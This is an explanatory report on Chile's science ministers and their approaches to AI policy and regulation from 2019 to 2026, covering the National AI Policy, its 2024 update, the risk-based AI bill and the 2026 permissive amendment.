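# Chile's Ministers of Science and their positions on AI policy since 2019

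## The ministry, its six ministers and what they can decide about AI

Chile's Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (the Ministry of Science) advises the president on research and technology. It has prepared the executive's main proposals on artificial intelligence: a National AI Policy in 2021, its 2024 update, a 2024 bill to regulate AI systems, and a December 2026 amendment that would replace the bill's text with a far more permissive one. Six ministers have led it under three presidents, and they have disagreed about how much the law should regulate AI.

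Congress created the ministry through Law 21.105, *Crea el Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación*, which the state gazette, the Diario Oficial, published on 13 August 2018. The articles on the ministry's purpose, functions and powers mention space activity but not AI. Before the law, Conicyt, a commission under the Ministry of Education, distributed public research money, and no single institution coordinated the country's research. Scientists marched in 2017 and 2018 to demand more from the government. While the bill was in Congress, the Centro de Políticas Públicas UC (2018), a policy centre at the Universidad Católica, convened a group of the university's experts four times to review it. The centre noted that the number of new PhDs with Conicyt funding had grown from 614 to a projected 850 in 2018, but thought the country still had gaps to close.

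The ministry opened on 1 October 2019, according to an official report by its undersecretary's office, the Subsecretaría de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación. The first minister's term began more than nine months earlier because a transitional article let the president appoint a minister to set up the ministry before it opened.

### The six ministers

| Minister | In office | President | Profession | Main act on AI |
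| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrés Couve | 17 December 2018 – 11 March 2022 | Sebastián Piñera | Neurobiologist | National AI Policy (2021) |
| Flavio Salazar | 11 March 2022 – 6 September 2022 | Gabriel Boric | Immunologist | No new policy or government bill; the 2021 policy stayed in force |
| Silvia Díaz | 6 September 2022 – 10 March 2023 | Gabriel Boric | Chemist | No new policy or government bill; the 2021 policy stayed in force |
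| Aisén Etcheverry | 10 March 2023 – 23 July 2025 | Gabriel Boric | Lawyer | Policy update and AI bill (both 2024) |
| Aldo Valle | 25 July 2025 – 11 March 2026 | Gabriel Boric | Lawyer, former university rector | Took over the 2024 AI bill |
| Ximena Lincolao | 11 March 2026 – in office in December 2026 | José Antonio Kast | Technology entrepreneur | Amendment to replace the 2024 bill's text (2026) |

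Etcheverry took office on 10 March 2023, though some online lists give 16 August. Boric appointed her and four other ministers from 10 March by Decree 96, published in the Diario Oficial as *Nombra ministros y ministras de Estado en las carteras que indica* (2023). The decree on her resignation, published there as *Acepta renuncia de Ministra de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación* (2025), gives the same start date. The gazette did not print the appointment until 21 July 2023, but this did not affect her term, because appointment decrees order new ministers to start without waiting for the paperwork.

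Aisén Etcheverry resigned on 22 July 2025, effective the next day, and joined the president's staff as head of strategic planning (CNN Chile, *Aisén Etcheverry*). Valle's term began on 25 July by decree (Diario Oficial, *Nombra Ministro de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación*, 2025), so Chile had no appointed science minister for two days.

The other handovers were simpler. Salazar took office with Boric's first cabinet (Diario Oficial, *Nombra ministros y ministras de Estado en las carteras que indica*, 2022). Díaz, who has a doctorate in chemistry, replaced him in the September 2022 reshuffle (Brasil de Fato, 2022). Valle's resignation took effect on the day Lincolao started (Diario Oficial, *Acepta renuncias voluntarias de ministras y ministros de Estado que indica*, 2026). Lincolao's appointment was published with her surname as "Linconao" (Diario Oficial, *Nombra ministros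 de Estado en las carteras que indica*, 2026).

The ministers' positions on AI closely match their professions. Three scientists relied on policy alone, two lawyers backed a regulatory bill, and an entrepreneur wants a permissive law. Etcheverry, one of the lawyers, had worked on intellectual property and digital transformation in government and was the first director of the state research agency, according to AS/COA's *Aisén Etcheverry*. Lincolao, the entrepreneur, worked in civic technology in the United States, as Corvalán described in *Ximena Lincolao, ministra de Ciencia que se formó en EE.UU*. But six ministers are a very small sample, and other things changed at the same time. ChatGPT came out three months before Etcheverry took office, and Lincolao arrived with a new president from the opposite political camp.

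### What a minister can do without Congress

Ministers have the most freedom when they make policy. Under article 20 of the founding law, the minister proposes a national science policy for each presidential term, and the president approves it by supreme decree, which the president signs personally, without a vote in Congress. The first such policy was Decree 4 of March 2020, in the Diario Oficial's *Aprueba "Política Nacional de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación"* (2020). It was based partly on article 32, number 6 of the Constitution, which gives the president a general power to make rules on matters that do not require a statute. The National AI Policy was also issued by decree, in 2021. Using a decree saves a government years of legislative work, but such a policy can only give tasks to the state's own ministries. It puts no duties on companies, and the next president can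 replace it with another decree.

The minister also has indirect control over research funding. The ministry designs grant programmes, including their aims, entry requirements and selection criteria, and each year it sets the overall amounts for science and for technology in the main national research fund. The National Research and Development Agency (ANID), a separate public body, runs the competitions, and its director awards the grants on the recommendation of expert committees. A minister can therefore create a programme for AI research but cannot choose who receives the grants.

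Article 5 allows the ministry to take part in international scientific and technological bodies and to sign cooperation agreements with companies as well as states. Lincolao has used these powers often. In July 2026 she attended a United Nations forum on AI governance in Geneva with representatives of more than 100 countries, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). In September she took a delegation to Washington to learn from other countries' experience with AI standards and governance (Corvalán, *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*, 2026). She has also signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. CNN Chile's *Tras tensiones en el Ministerio de Ciencia* (2026) reported doubts about whether the deal involves handing over personal data of citizens or the state. The ministry's powers do not extend to treaties,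 which the president concludes and Congress has to approve.

Articles 4 and 5 give the minister no authority to inspect AI companies, fine them or take their products off the market. The ministry can ask private bodies for information, commission studies, and write manuals of good practice for research. Its remit in innovation also stops before commercialisation. Business innovation belongs to the Ministry of Economy and to CORFO, the state development agency, on whose council the science minister has one seat. This remit is an odd fit for AI regulation, which mostly concerns products already on sale. The ministry drafts Chile's AI rules, but Congress would have to give it or another body the power to enforce them.

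### Where Finance, Segpres and Congress come in

Measures that bind companies or reduce tax revenue fall under other officials' authority. The science minister chairs a committee with the ministers of Finance, Economy and Education, but it only advises the president on science policy. To introduce a bill, the minister needs the president's signature and must get the bill past two other ministries. The Finance Ministry oversees spending and taxes. The Ministry General Secretariat of the Presidency (Segpres) mainly coordinates between the presidential palace and Congress, according to *Presidente Boric nombra a Álvaro Elizalde como nuevo ministro Segpres* (La Región Hoy, 2023).

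In late 2026, Lincolao's draft of a new AI law drew technical, legal and fiscal objections from Segpres, Finance and the president's advisers, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The draft offered technology firms accelerated depreciation of 100%, which lets a firm deduct the whole cost of an asset from its taxable profit at once. T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the finance minister's team rejected the tax break.

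A Chilean bill starts either as a message (*mensaje*) from the president, which is how a minister's draft becomes a bill, or as a motion (*moción*) from a group of deputies or senators. Each chamber in turn votes on the general idea and then on the articles. If the second chamber changes the text, the first votes on the changes, and a joint committee looks for a compromise if the two cannot agree. The president then signs the result into law or returns it with objections.

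Under the Constitution, only the president can introduce bills on some subjects, including taxes and the creation and functions of public bodies. Legislators therefore cannot create an AI regulator by motion and need the executive to propose it by message.

Both the president and legislators can propose amendments (*indicaciones*) as a bill moves through Congress. A substitute amendment (*indicación sustitutiva*) replaces the bill's text. The government filed one for the AI bill in the Senate on Friday 4 December 2026, as Olmos and Rivera (2026) reported in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*. The Constitution admits only amendments that relate directly to a bill's core ideas, and opponents could argue about whether a bill that restricts AI and a bill that frees it share the same core ideas. Since the Senate is the second chamber for this bill, a new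 text would go back to the deputies, who have already approved a different one.

### Three ideas of what the state should do

Suppose a company wants to sell Chilean employers a program that ranks job applicants.

When the government issues a policy without a statute, it sets aims for itself, such as training specialists or funding research, and does not ask Congress to pass anything. The policy places no new duties on companies. If a company's hiring program scores women lower, the applicants have only the protection that existing labour, data and discrimination law gives them.

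Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm, and can ban the most harmful ones. A law of this type would normally treat a program that ranks job applicants as high-risk, because it can keep people from getting a job. The company selling the program would have to take precautions before anyone was harmed, such as checking its data for bias, keeping records and making sure that a person can overrule the program. It would have few or no duties for a program that recommends films.

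An enabling framework law is also a statute, but it sets general principles, allows AI without prior authorisation and leaves penalties to other laws. Under such a law, the company could start selling the program at once. A woman the program had marked down would have to go to court afterwards, under labour or discrimination law.

On the day of its first sale, a company is in nearly the same position under an enabling framework law as under a mere policy. The two differ later, because a statute binds judges and future governments until Congress changes it. Lincolao told Olmos and Rivera that her text "enshrines the freedom to innovate". If a later minister tried to tighten the rules by decree, a company could invoke a freedom of that sort against the change, which it could not do under a policy that was itself set by decree.

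Supporters of risk-based regulation and supporters of an enabling law disagree mostly about when the law should intervene. The first group thinks some harms are serious enough, or hard enough to prove afterwards, that the law should act before they happen. The second thinks that advance checks will stop useful products along with harmful ones, and that existing law can deal with the harmful ones. The experts in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) describe the difficulty as cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Actual texts also mix the two approaches. Lincolao's amendment is permissive towards companies, but according to Olmos and Rivera it has a strong focus on the state.

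Three international texts form the background to the Chilean ministers' choices. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Chile, adopted its AI Principles, which are non-binding standards for AI that respects human rights and democratic values. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which is also non-binding and turns ethical principles into advice for specific fields such as education, health and data policy. The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law in the European Union. It bans some uses of AI and puts heavier duties on high-risk ones. Lincolao traces Chile's 2024 bill to the European approach and, as T13 reported, prefers the examples of the United States and Singapore.

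### A minister's words and a minister's signature

A minister's statements in interviews can differ from the documents the minister signs, and the two are different kinds of evidence of a position. Lincolao told La Tercera, a Santiago newspaper, that the conversation about AI cannot have a tone of fear, "because fear paralyses" (Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*). In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she spoke of enabling development, testing and experimentation "at all levels". Those are her own views, or at least the ones she wanted voters and companies to hear, and they did not commit the government to anything.

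A bill or a decree commits the government, but many people shape it, and formally it is not the minister's. In November 2023, the executive proposed a new foresight body in a bill that also amended the Ministry of Science's founding law. The text opened with "In use of my constitutional powers", where "my" referred to Boric (Presidencia de la República's *Mensaje N° 242-371* (2023)). A minister's signature on such a text shows that the minister found it acceptable, but not that the minister agreed with every line or got everything they wanted. Lincolao, for example, included a tax break in her draft, but Finance rejected it. The amendment of 4 December left tax incentives for later debate, so someone who read only the amendment would not know that she had asked for one.

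Some statements are only partial evidence of a minister's personal views. In June 2025 CNN Chile described Etcheverry as the government's general secretary, who speaks for the whole cabinet, so her public statements from those weeks are weaker evidence of her own views than her earlier ones. The report from the undersecretary's office opens with a letter signed only by Couve, in which he described the ministry as a promoter and coordinator of research and of the use of evidence in government decisions.

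## An AI policy without a law under Couve, Salazar and Díaz, 2019–2023

Chile's first National AI Policy took a little over two years to make. President Sebastián Piñera asked for it in August 2019, while Andrés Couve was still setting up the Ministry of Science, and Couve launched it less than five months before he left office. There is little record of what his successors, Flavio Salazar and Silvia Díaz, thought of it.

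### How the ministry made the policy

In the first half of 2019, officials from the Ministry of Science, the Ministry of Economy and Segpres compared other countries' published AI strategies. They also identified more than 30 AI projects inside the Chilean state, some running and some still planned. Piñera saw the results and ordered a policy and an action plan, according to the Ministerio de Ciencia's decree, *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021).

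In September 2019 the ministry formed a committee of 12 experts. That month a Senate committee gave Piñera and Couve its own report on the urgency of an AI strategy, and two academics who had led the writing of that report joined the ministry's committee. Ten of the 12 experts held university posts, according to biographies in a later edition of the policy, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023). The other two were María Pérez, a data scientist at Airbnb, and Aisén Etcheverry, who then ran ANID and later became minister. A parallel group brought together 12 ministries, four public agencies and the judiciary.

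The government had planned to launch the policy in April 2020, but social unrest and then COVID-19 delayed it, according to the OECD's *AI National Policy* (2025). The ministry consulted the public in 2020. It published a tentative table of contents for the policy and invited people to organise their own discussions. About 1,300 people took part in 70 of these discussions, another 400 attended 69 regional meetings, and thousands watched 15 webinars.

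The ministry reported more than 8,000 participants in the decree but more than 7,000 in the report on the later consultation. The difference probably comes from the webinars, whose audience the ministry gave as 5,300 in some places and 6,600 in others. On either count, about three-quarters or more of the participants took part by attending webinars, a fairly weak form of participation.

The ministry then put a full draft online from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021 and received 209 responses, mostly from individuals. The respondents were not representative of Chile's population. According to the ministry's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), 71% were men, 59% had a master's degree or a doctorate, and half lived in the Santiago region. Nobody answered from Antofagasta, Maule or O'Higgins.

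About 87% of respondents agreed with the draft's general aim. The draft had put infrastructure ahead of talent, though, and some respondents objected to buying equipment before training people. In response, the ministry put talent first, reasoning that skilled people would let Chile supply AI solutions before it consumed other countries' technology. It also made training existing workers a separate objective.

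On 24 June 2021 the committee of ministers that advises the president on science backed the AI policy and agreed to oversee it. Piñera and Couve signed it as Decree 20 on 20 September. Couve launched it on 28 October at Cerro Calán, the site of an astronomical observatory in Santiago (GobLab UAI, 2021). The state gazette published the decree on 3 December.

### What the state promised

The ministry set ten-year goals for Chile to be above the OECD average in AI and the most advanced country in Latin America and the Caribbean by 2031. It grouped the work under three axes: enabling factors; development and adoption; and ethics, regulation and social effects.

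The enabling factors were people, infrastructure and data. The ministry promised AI teaching materials for schools, changes to the curriculum, training for teachers and workers, and enough master's and doctoral graduates to match the OECD average. It cited a shortfall of about 65,000 professionals a year in digital technologies. At the launch, Etcheverry gave the same figure as the number of people Chile needed in AI, a much narrower field. Only 57% of homes had residential internet, so the infrastructure plans began with fibre and 5G. The stated goal was a technology hub for the southern hemisphere. For data, the ministry promised to push for a pending reform of the personal-data law, drawing on the EU's data protection regulation, and to open more state data to researchers and companies.

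Under the policy's development and adoption plans, the state would bring AI research up to the OECD average, support joint projects between universities and industry, and help start-ups find investors. It would also train company boards and civil servants, and change procurement rules so that public bodies could buy AI systems properly and had incentives to buy Chilean ones. The country was starting from a low base. In one survey the ministry cited, 78% of companies did not use their data to make decisions. Chile also had no official measure of how productive AI was in its economy, so the ministry's first objective in this area was to create one.

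The ethics axis covered the widest mix of subjects, as the ministry acknowledged, from cybersecurity and intellectual property to the share of women in AI research. On jobs, the ministry cited widely differing estimates. One put the average probability of automation in Chile at between 42% and 52% of occupations, while another expected automation to affect 13% of jobs by about 2030. The ministry promised better labour-market data, retraining and support for families while workers changed jobs. Companies were to tell consumers when they used AI and how they had reached a decision, such as refusing someone a service. State bodies were to give clear information about the algorithms behind their decisions.

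On regulation, the ministry promised to review existing law and decide which rules to repeal or update. It would design an "agile" institution to advise the existing regulators, write guides to good practice and look into regulatory sandboxes.

The Ministerio de Ciencia set out the details in a separate document, the *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. It planned a working group that would classify AI applications by how critical they were and decide how to control each class, through self-regulation or bills. This is close to the idea behind risk-based regulation. Couve's ministry had therefore not ruled out an AI law, and had already outlined how one might classify applications.

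### Couve's case for starting with a policy

During the consultation, Couve argued that Chile needed an AI strategy because AI had been part of most people's lives for some time. InvestChile, the state investment agency, reported his remarks in *Chile to have a National Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

On the day the AI policy was launched, Couve told El Mercurio that AI is going to make decisions and that those decisions have to reflect Chile's values and distinctive character (*Chile da a conocer su primera politica de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2021). He did not think the international debate could supply those values, because the northern hemisphere had led it and "the vision of the south is missing". He also stressed that Piñera had wanted a participatory policy that included universities, companies and the regions.

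These premises support holding a national discussion before anyone writes rules. They don't show that the result should be a policy rather than a law, since Congress could write Chilean values into a statute. They also depend on the discussion having identified what Chileans value, and 209 mostly well-educated respondents are weak evidence that it did. The ministry seems to have recognized this gap, since its action plan included a study of how ethical principles relate to uses of AI in Chile, due to start in 2022, after the launch.

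In the decree, the ministry justified holding back on legislation by arguing that the global discussion of AI rules was recent and far from finished, and that Latin America was behind in it. It also argued that the technology was changing quickly, so any rules would need constant revision, which is difficult with rigid statutes, and that rules copied from abroad might not fit Chile. The ministry therefore preferred a flexible framework, voluntary commitments from companies, and an ecosystem that was "not over-regulated". Couve signed the decree, so he at least accepted this reasoning, but he did not address the timing of AI regulation in the El Mercurio interview.

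I think this part of the policy is weakest at providing certainty, which was the ministry's stated objective for it. The ministry complained that slow progress on regulation left people unsure whether to invest in AI or adopt it. Flexible guidance can keep up with the technology, but a company that wants to know its liabilities five years ahead learns more from a statute than from a guide that officials can rewrite.

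Couve was open to legislation. He told El Mercurio that the policy's measures included asking for faster progress on the data protection law and having a specialised agency enforce it. He also wanted algorithms to be transparent, their decisions to be explainable, and developers to avoid bias. His undersecretary, Carolina Torrealba, said at the launch that the aim was to build "an ethical stance" along with concrete actions, Radio Antillanca reported.

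On talent, Couve said that people saw the displacement of workers as one of AI's greatest risks, so his ministry had to work with the Labour and Economy ministries and CORFO on training courses and certificates for AI skills. At the launch, Etcheverry argued for infrastructure, saying that Chile would have no AI at all without connectivity, storage and data.

The ministry wanted Chile to help write international AI principles, not just sign them. It cited a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, none of them from Latin America or Africa. Chile had endorsed the OECD's principles and had taken part in a UN advisory committee on AI since 2020. In the action plan, the ministry and the Foreign Ministry had a confirmed commitment to take part in international forums from 2022, but a proposal for a Latin American bloc with more negotiating power was still only a recommendation. Chile was not the first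 country in its region to have a strategy. Semanario Local reported that Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Colombia had recently presented theirs.

### Money, deadlines and duties

On launch day, Juan Velásquez, an engineering professor at the Universidad de Chile and a member of the expert committee, told El Mercurio that the work would come to nothing without the necessary resources. He wanted the policy to have a set budget and to be led by a minister or, preferably, the president. He also wanted it to belong to the state rather than to one government.

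The decree partly addressed his point about leadership by putting the committee of ministers in charge of execution. But the committee could not make the Finance Ministry pay for anything, and Couve gave no answer about money in the article.

The action plan supports Velásquez's claim. The ministry had said in the decree that the plan would give deadlines and responsible bodies. The plan lists a responsible body, a status and a starting year for each initiative, but it has no budget and no column for an end date. Many initiatives were also less firm than the launch suggested. The ministry labelled an initiative a "recommendation" when the body responsible for it had not confirmed it. Of the 113 initiatives in the first two axes, 71 had that label, as did 5 of the 11 on ethics. One proposal, to place PhD students in technology companies, appears twice, once as under way and once as a recommendation.

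Some of the policy's central items were still unconfirmed recommendations. One was the request to speed up the data protection bill, even though Couve used it as an example in his interview. Another was a new institution to supervise AI systems. Couve's Ministry of Science, the only body responsible for the institution, had promised it in the decree but had not yet confirmed that it would build it.

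In 2020 the ministry ran a pilot that directed some Becas Chile grants, the state scholarships for study abroad, to doctorates in AI and related technology. That October, Couve defended suspending the whole 2021 call for Becas Chile as a difficult but necessary cut in El Mercurio de Antofagasta's *Hemos tenido problemas de comunicación, de confianza* (2020). A year later the AI policy promised more targeted scholarships, but it had no protected budget and nothing in it would have prevented another cut.

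Velásquez also worried that Chile's data protection law had fallen behind. Personalised medicine will need a patient's DNA and full medical history, he said, and a private health insurer that learns of a tendency to diabetes might treat it as a pre-existing condition or refuse cover. He thought the law had to settle such cases. Couve's answer was the data protection bill, but until Congress passed it, the policy gave patients no new right against their insurers.

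### Salazar and Díaz

About half of the initiatives in the first two axes had a 2022 start date. Couve left in March of that year, so most of that work fell to two ministers who each served about six months.

Little is documented about Salazar's and Díaz's positions on AI. Salazar had been the Universidad de Chile's vice-rector for research. No documented statement from him shows whether he agreed with Couve about flexible rules. He may have supported the policy or had other priorities.

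Before joining the ministry, Díaz was deputy director and scientific director, between 2018 and 2022, of the foundation that organises Congreso Futuro, a large annual science conference in Chile. That work would have put her close to debates about new technology, but it is not evidence of a view on regulation. Neither minister has a documented position on international AI rules.

It is also hard to tell how much of Couve's plan they carried out. A later official account, published by the Chilean news site Mediabanco, credited the policy with research centres, new funds and targeted postgraduate scholarships, and cited a regional index ranking Chile first in areas such as training and connectivity. But the government had an interest in presenting the policy as a success, and the scholarship pilot began before the policy.

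A month after replacing Díaz, Etcheverry reconvened the 2021 experts, with some new members, to resume the discussion in light of ChatGPT and similar systems, according to Mediabanco. Couve's policy stayed in force for another year, until Etcheverry's ministry updated it through a decree dated 11 April 2024 (Ministerio de Ciencia, *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”*, 2025).

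## Regulation by level of risk under Etcheverry and Valle, 2023–2026

Aisén Etcheverry presented an updated National AI Policy in May 2024. She also backed a law to accompany it, the 2024 AI bill, which President Boric sent to Congress the same month. Her ministry thought Chile had a good strategy but no law to back it and no institution to supervise AI's risks, according to its later handover report, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*. Aldo Valle replaced her in July 2025 and saw the bill through the Chamber of Deputies.

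### The 2024 policy update

The new action plan divided 177 actions among 14 ministries, which had to track progress every six months. The ministries responsible had already committed to the 100 actions due by 2026, within Boric's term, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024). The plan was firmer than Couve's, which had no end dates. Its actions included adding AI to the preschool curriculum, offering AI courses for small firms, and setting ethical rules for publishing health databases.

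The handover report's chapter on the AI policy doesn't say how many actions were completed, so it doesn't show whether the government met its own deadline. The ministry reported that it had built a network of AI contacts in 18 ministries and public services, and that a council of ministers on AI had met for the first time in 2025. The ministry advised the next government to start a new cycle of the plan for 2026–2028, with better measures of progress.

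Most of the new content was about governance and ethics. The ministry held an online consultation on that part of the policy from January to March 2024, and 640 people took part, according to the ministry's decree. That was about three times as many as had commented on Couve's draft. Between 78% and 92% of participants agreed or strongly agreed with each proposal. The ministry also added five subjects: international coordination, the environment, inclusion, children, and culture.

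At the launch, Etcheverry said that 24% of Chile's microbusinesses, 30% of its small and medium-sized firms and 35% of its large companies were adopting AI. She said adoption raised productivity and was part of Boric's growth agenda.

### AI in public services

More than 100 public services were already using AI when Etcheverry presented the policy. They had no common guidance on buying it or judging its risks until December 2023, when the Ministry of Science and Segpres issued a circular on using AI responsibly, with criteria for transparency, explainability, personal data and discrimination.

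Etcheverry promoted the state's own projects as examples. Her slides for a business audience, ICARE's *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), list a risk alert for victims of domestic violence, a tool for detecting criminal networks and a program that manages hospital waiting lists. In 2024 her ministry and CORFO also offered up to US$7 million per project to build supercomputers for AI, if the winners reserved at least 10% of the capacity for the public sector. Two projects won in April 2025, but neither had received money by the time of the handover report.

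The ministry sponsored a transparency project run by GobLab, the public-innovation laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. GobLab keeps a public register of the algorithms that state bodies use. The register grew from 50 entries in 2021 to 117 in the ministry's latest count. GobLab also developed three open-source tools: a form for documenting how a system works, a test for bias in predictive models, and a method for assessing a system's likely effects on people's rights. The state pensions and benefits institute has used the project's tools on its own systems.

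GobLab wrote a disclosure standard with the Council for Transparency, the state body that oversees access to public information. The standard is voluntary, so agencies that don't want to disclose information can ignore it.

### How the 2024 AI bill worked

Etcheverry explained the bill by contrasting an algorithm built to influence emotions with one that recommends music, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024). The bill treated the two differently by sorting uses of AI into four risk categories. The bill's fines are set in monthly tax units (UTM), which rise with inflation; 20,000 UTM were worth about US$1.4 million in 2024.

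| Category | What belongs in it | Example | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable risk (banned) | Uses incompatible with fundamental rights | Sexual deepfakes that exploit children | 20,000 UTM |
| High risk | Significant risk to health, safety, rights, consumers or the environment | Filtering job applications | 10,000 UTM |
| Limited risk | Minor risk of manipulation, deception or error when people interact with the system | A public service's chatbot | 5,000 UTM |
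| No evident risk | Everything else | Film and song recommendations | None listed |

The bill covered firms that sold or used AI systems in Chile, as well as foreign firms if people in Chile used their systems' output.

The company would then classify its own system. Etcheverry stressed that the system would not need a certificate or an official review before going on sale. The bill defined the banned uses but described the high-risk and limited-risk categories only in general terms. A technical advisory council, with members from government, business, universities and civil society, would propose specific uses for those two categories and say how companies should comply.

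Next, the company would follow the rules for its category, which for a chatbot mainly meant telling people they were talking to a machine. The future Personal Data Protection Agency would supervise companies and impose the fines, and a company could appeal to the courts. Because the maximum fines were fixed sums, they would hurt a small Chilean firm far more than a multinational.

The bill would also let public bodies set up regulatory sandboxes in their own fields. A developer and the public body would agree on a plan to test a system for a limited time before it went on the market. A developer that kept to the plan could avoid administrative penalties, but the authorities could stop the test if they found a serious risk. Smaller firms would get training, a say in the advisory council and, as far as the budget allowed, priority access to sandboxes.

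Etcheverry's contrast is clear at the extremes, but music also affects people's emotions, and the bill would distinguish between music apps by the harm they are likely to cause. In the message that opened the bill, *Proyecto de Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), the government singled out techniques that exploit a group's vulnerabilities to change its behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. An app that suggests cheerful songs would have no evident risk. An app that identified depressed teenagers and chose songs to keep them listening, in a way that harmed their health, could be banned.

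### A harder case: the hospital waiting list

In her slides, Etcheverry mentions Laura, the program that manages waiting lists at a Santiago hospital, but doesn't say what it decides. Its risk level under the bill would depend on that. A program that only phones patients to confirm appointments is similar to the public-service chatbot, so it would have limited risk. A mistake by a program that decides who has surgery first could delay a patient's treatment by months, so that program would almost certainly be high-risk. If Laura moved patients down the list because they were poor or had missed appointments, a lawyer could argue that this was social scoring, which the government wanted to ban when it led to unfair treatment.

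The program's developer and the hospital would judge this themselves. They would have an incentive to describe the program as an aid to doctors, since a tool that assists seems less risky than one that decides. A patient who dropped down the list might never find out why, and so might never complain to the agency.

Even if the agency discovered the problem and fined those responsible, the patient would gain little. In *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, the Universidad Católica academics Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) objected that the bill's risk system offered no compensation to the person harmed. They generally wanted lighter regulation than the government did, but they proposed that public bodies should have an AI system audited before using it to decide on people's rights or benefits. For a public hospital, that would be stricter than letting the operator classify the system.

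### Etcheverry's case for a law and the objections to it

Etcheverry started from the premise that AI makes companies more productive, so Chile should want more of it. In its message, the government added that the same techniques can harm people, such as by reinforcing prejudice, and that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity are a challenge for traditional regulation. The amount of harm depends on how people use a system, so the legal duties should also depend on its use. Companies also need predictable rules. Finally, Etcheverry said a bill with elements of European law would fit well with the rules of the countries Chile trades technology with.

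*Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a set of slides from the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS), also argues that a few companies and countries control the chips, cloud services and large models Chile depends on, and that Chile risks having to live by rules that others write. This is a reason to have some national rules, but not a reason to prefer rules based on risk categories.

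Critics mostly doubted that the bill would make the rules predictable, though few disputed that AI can do harm. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, Amazon told deputies that the unacceptable and high-risk categories were too broad and that the bill could contradict existing laws. ALAI, an association of internet companies, expected heavy paperwork and legal uncertainty. The Council for Transparency feared that Chile would regulate too much or too early, restricting systems that people already used. Civil-society groups pushed for stricter rules and, according to the ministry, worried about ethical gaps.

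The ministry's main reply was that the bill required no prior authorisation. Firms would therefore not have to wait for a permit, but they would still have to pay for compliance and could put their products in the wrong risk category. The ministry also met regularly with industry and academic experts and proposed amendments to make the text more precise and more favourable to innovation. It argued that clear limits would reduce lawsuits and reassure investors.

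The ministry had also worried about overregulation. It considered the deputies' earlier bill, from April 2023, too restrictive, and feared that copying a detailed foreign scheme would impose costs that Chilean start-ups could not afford. The government merged the deputies' bill with its own but used its own text as the base.

Amunátegui and colleagues objected to having a single AI law, not just to its wording. They saw AI as a general-purpose technology and thought a single law for it made about as much sense as a single law for electricity. A chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists in surgery raises questions of medical liability. They wanted to amend the laws for each sector and set common technical standards for building AI. Judges would start by presuming that a company certified as meeting those standards had taken due care, and would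 decide on compensation.

The critics seem right that a company developing a general-purpose model would have had to consider the model's risk category before knowing how customers would use it. The government could answer that its bill regulated uses of AI, so the same chatbot would fall into different categories in a shop and in an operating theatre. But article 6, as Amunátegui and colleagues quote it, defined "use" to include developing, testing and validating a system. A narrower definition could have removed much of the difficulty.

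Their own proposal would work less well for the patient on the waiting list, who would normally have to prove that someone was at fault. A patient who never learns that an algorithm was involved is unlikely to sue.

The other serious objection was that the data protection agency would get broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. The government's financial report recognised new spending only for one head of department in the Undersecretariat of Science. The Chamber's finance committee questioned the figures and recommended rejecting the article that funded the post. The government later deleted the article on grounds of austerity, which removed the committee's objection but did not give the agency more staff.

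### UNESCO and the Santiago Declaration

Etcheverry's first large international project was a UNESCO readiness assessment, which examines how prepared a country is to follow UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. More than 300 people took part in Chile between June and September 2023, in six regional workshops and one national online session. UNESCO published the results in October, and the ministry used them to update the policy.

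In the message accompanying the bill, the government called Chile the first country in the world to carry out the assessment. The ministry's handover report says only that it was the first in Latin America. UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, also called Chile the first in the region at the policy launch, where she praised the country for turning the results into action. She also listed tasks, including bringing more women into algorithm design and investing more in internet access and cybersecurity.

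In October 2023 Chile hosted the first Latin American and Caribbean summit on AI ethics, with UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank. Authorities from 24 countries took part. Under Couve, a Latin American bloc had been only a recommendation, but in the Santiago Declaration the participating countries agreed to create a permanent regional group on AI ethics, partly to give the region a common voice in global debates.

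A second declaration, in Montevideo in 2024, confirmed the group and approved a roadmap for 2024–2025. The organisers planned the third summit for October 2025 in the Dominican Republic but postponed it until early 2026, saying they wanted more senior politicians to attend.

In May 2025, Etcheverry met with the International Labour Organization in Geneva. They agreed on a joint agenda with Chile's Labour Ministry to include AI in labour market forecasts.

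### Latam-GPT, from Etcheverry to Valle

Latam-GPT is a language model meant to handle Latin America's languages, laws and institutions better than models trained mostly on English text. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) proposed it in 2023, and Etcheverry's ministry decided to support it. In April 2025 the ministry, CENIA and CAF signed an agreement for CAF to provide US$250,000. Brazil joined the same month.

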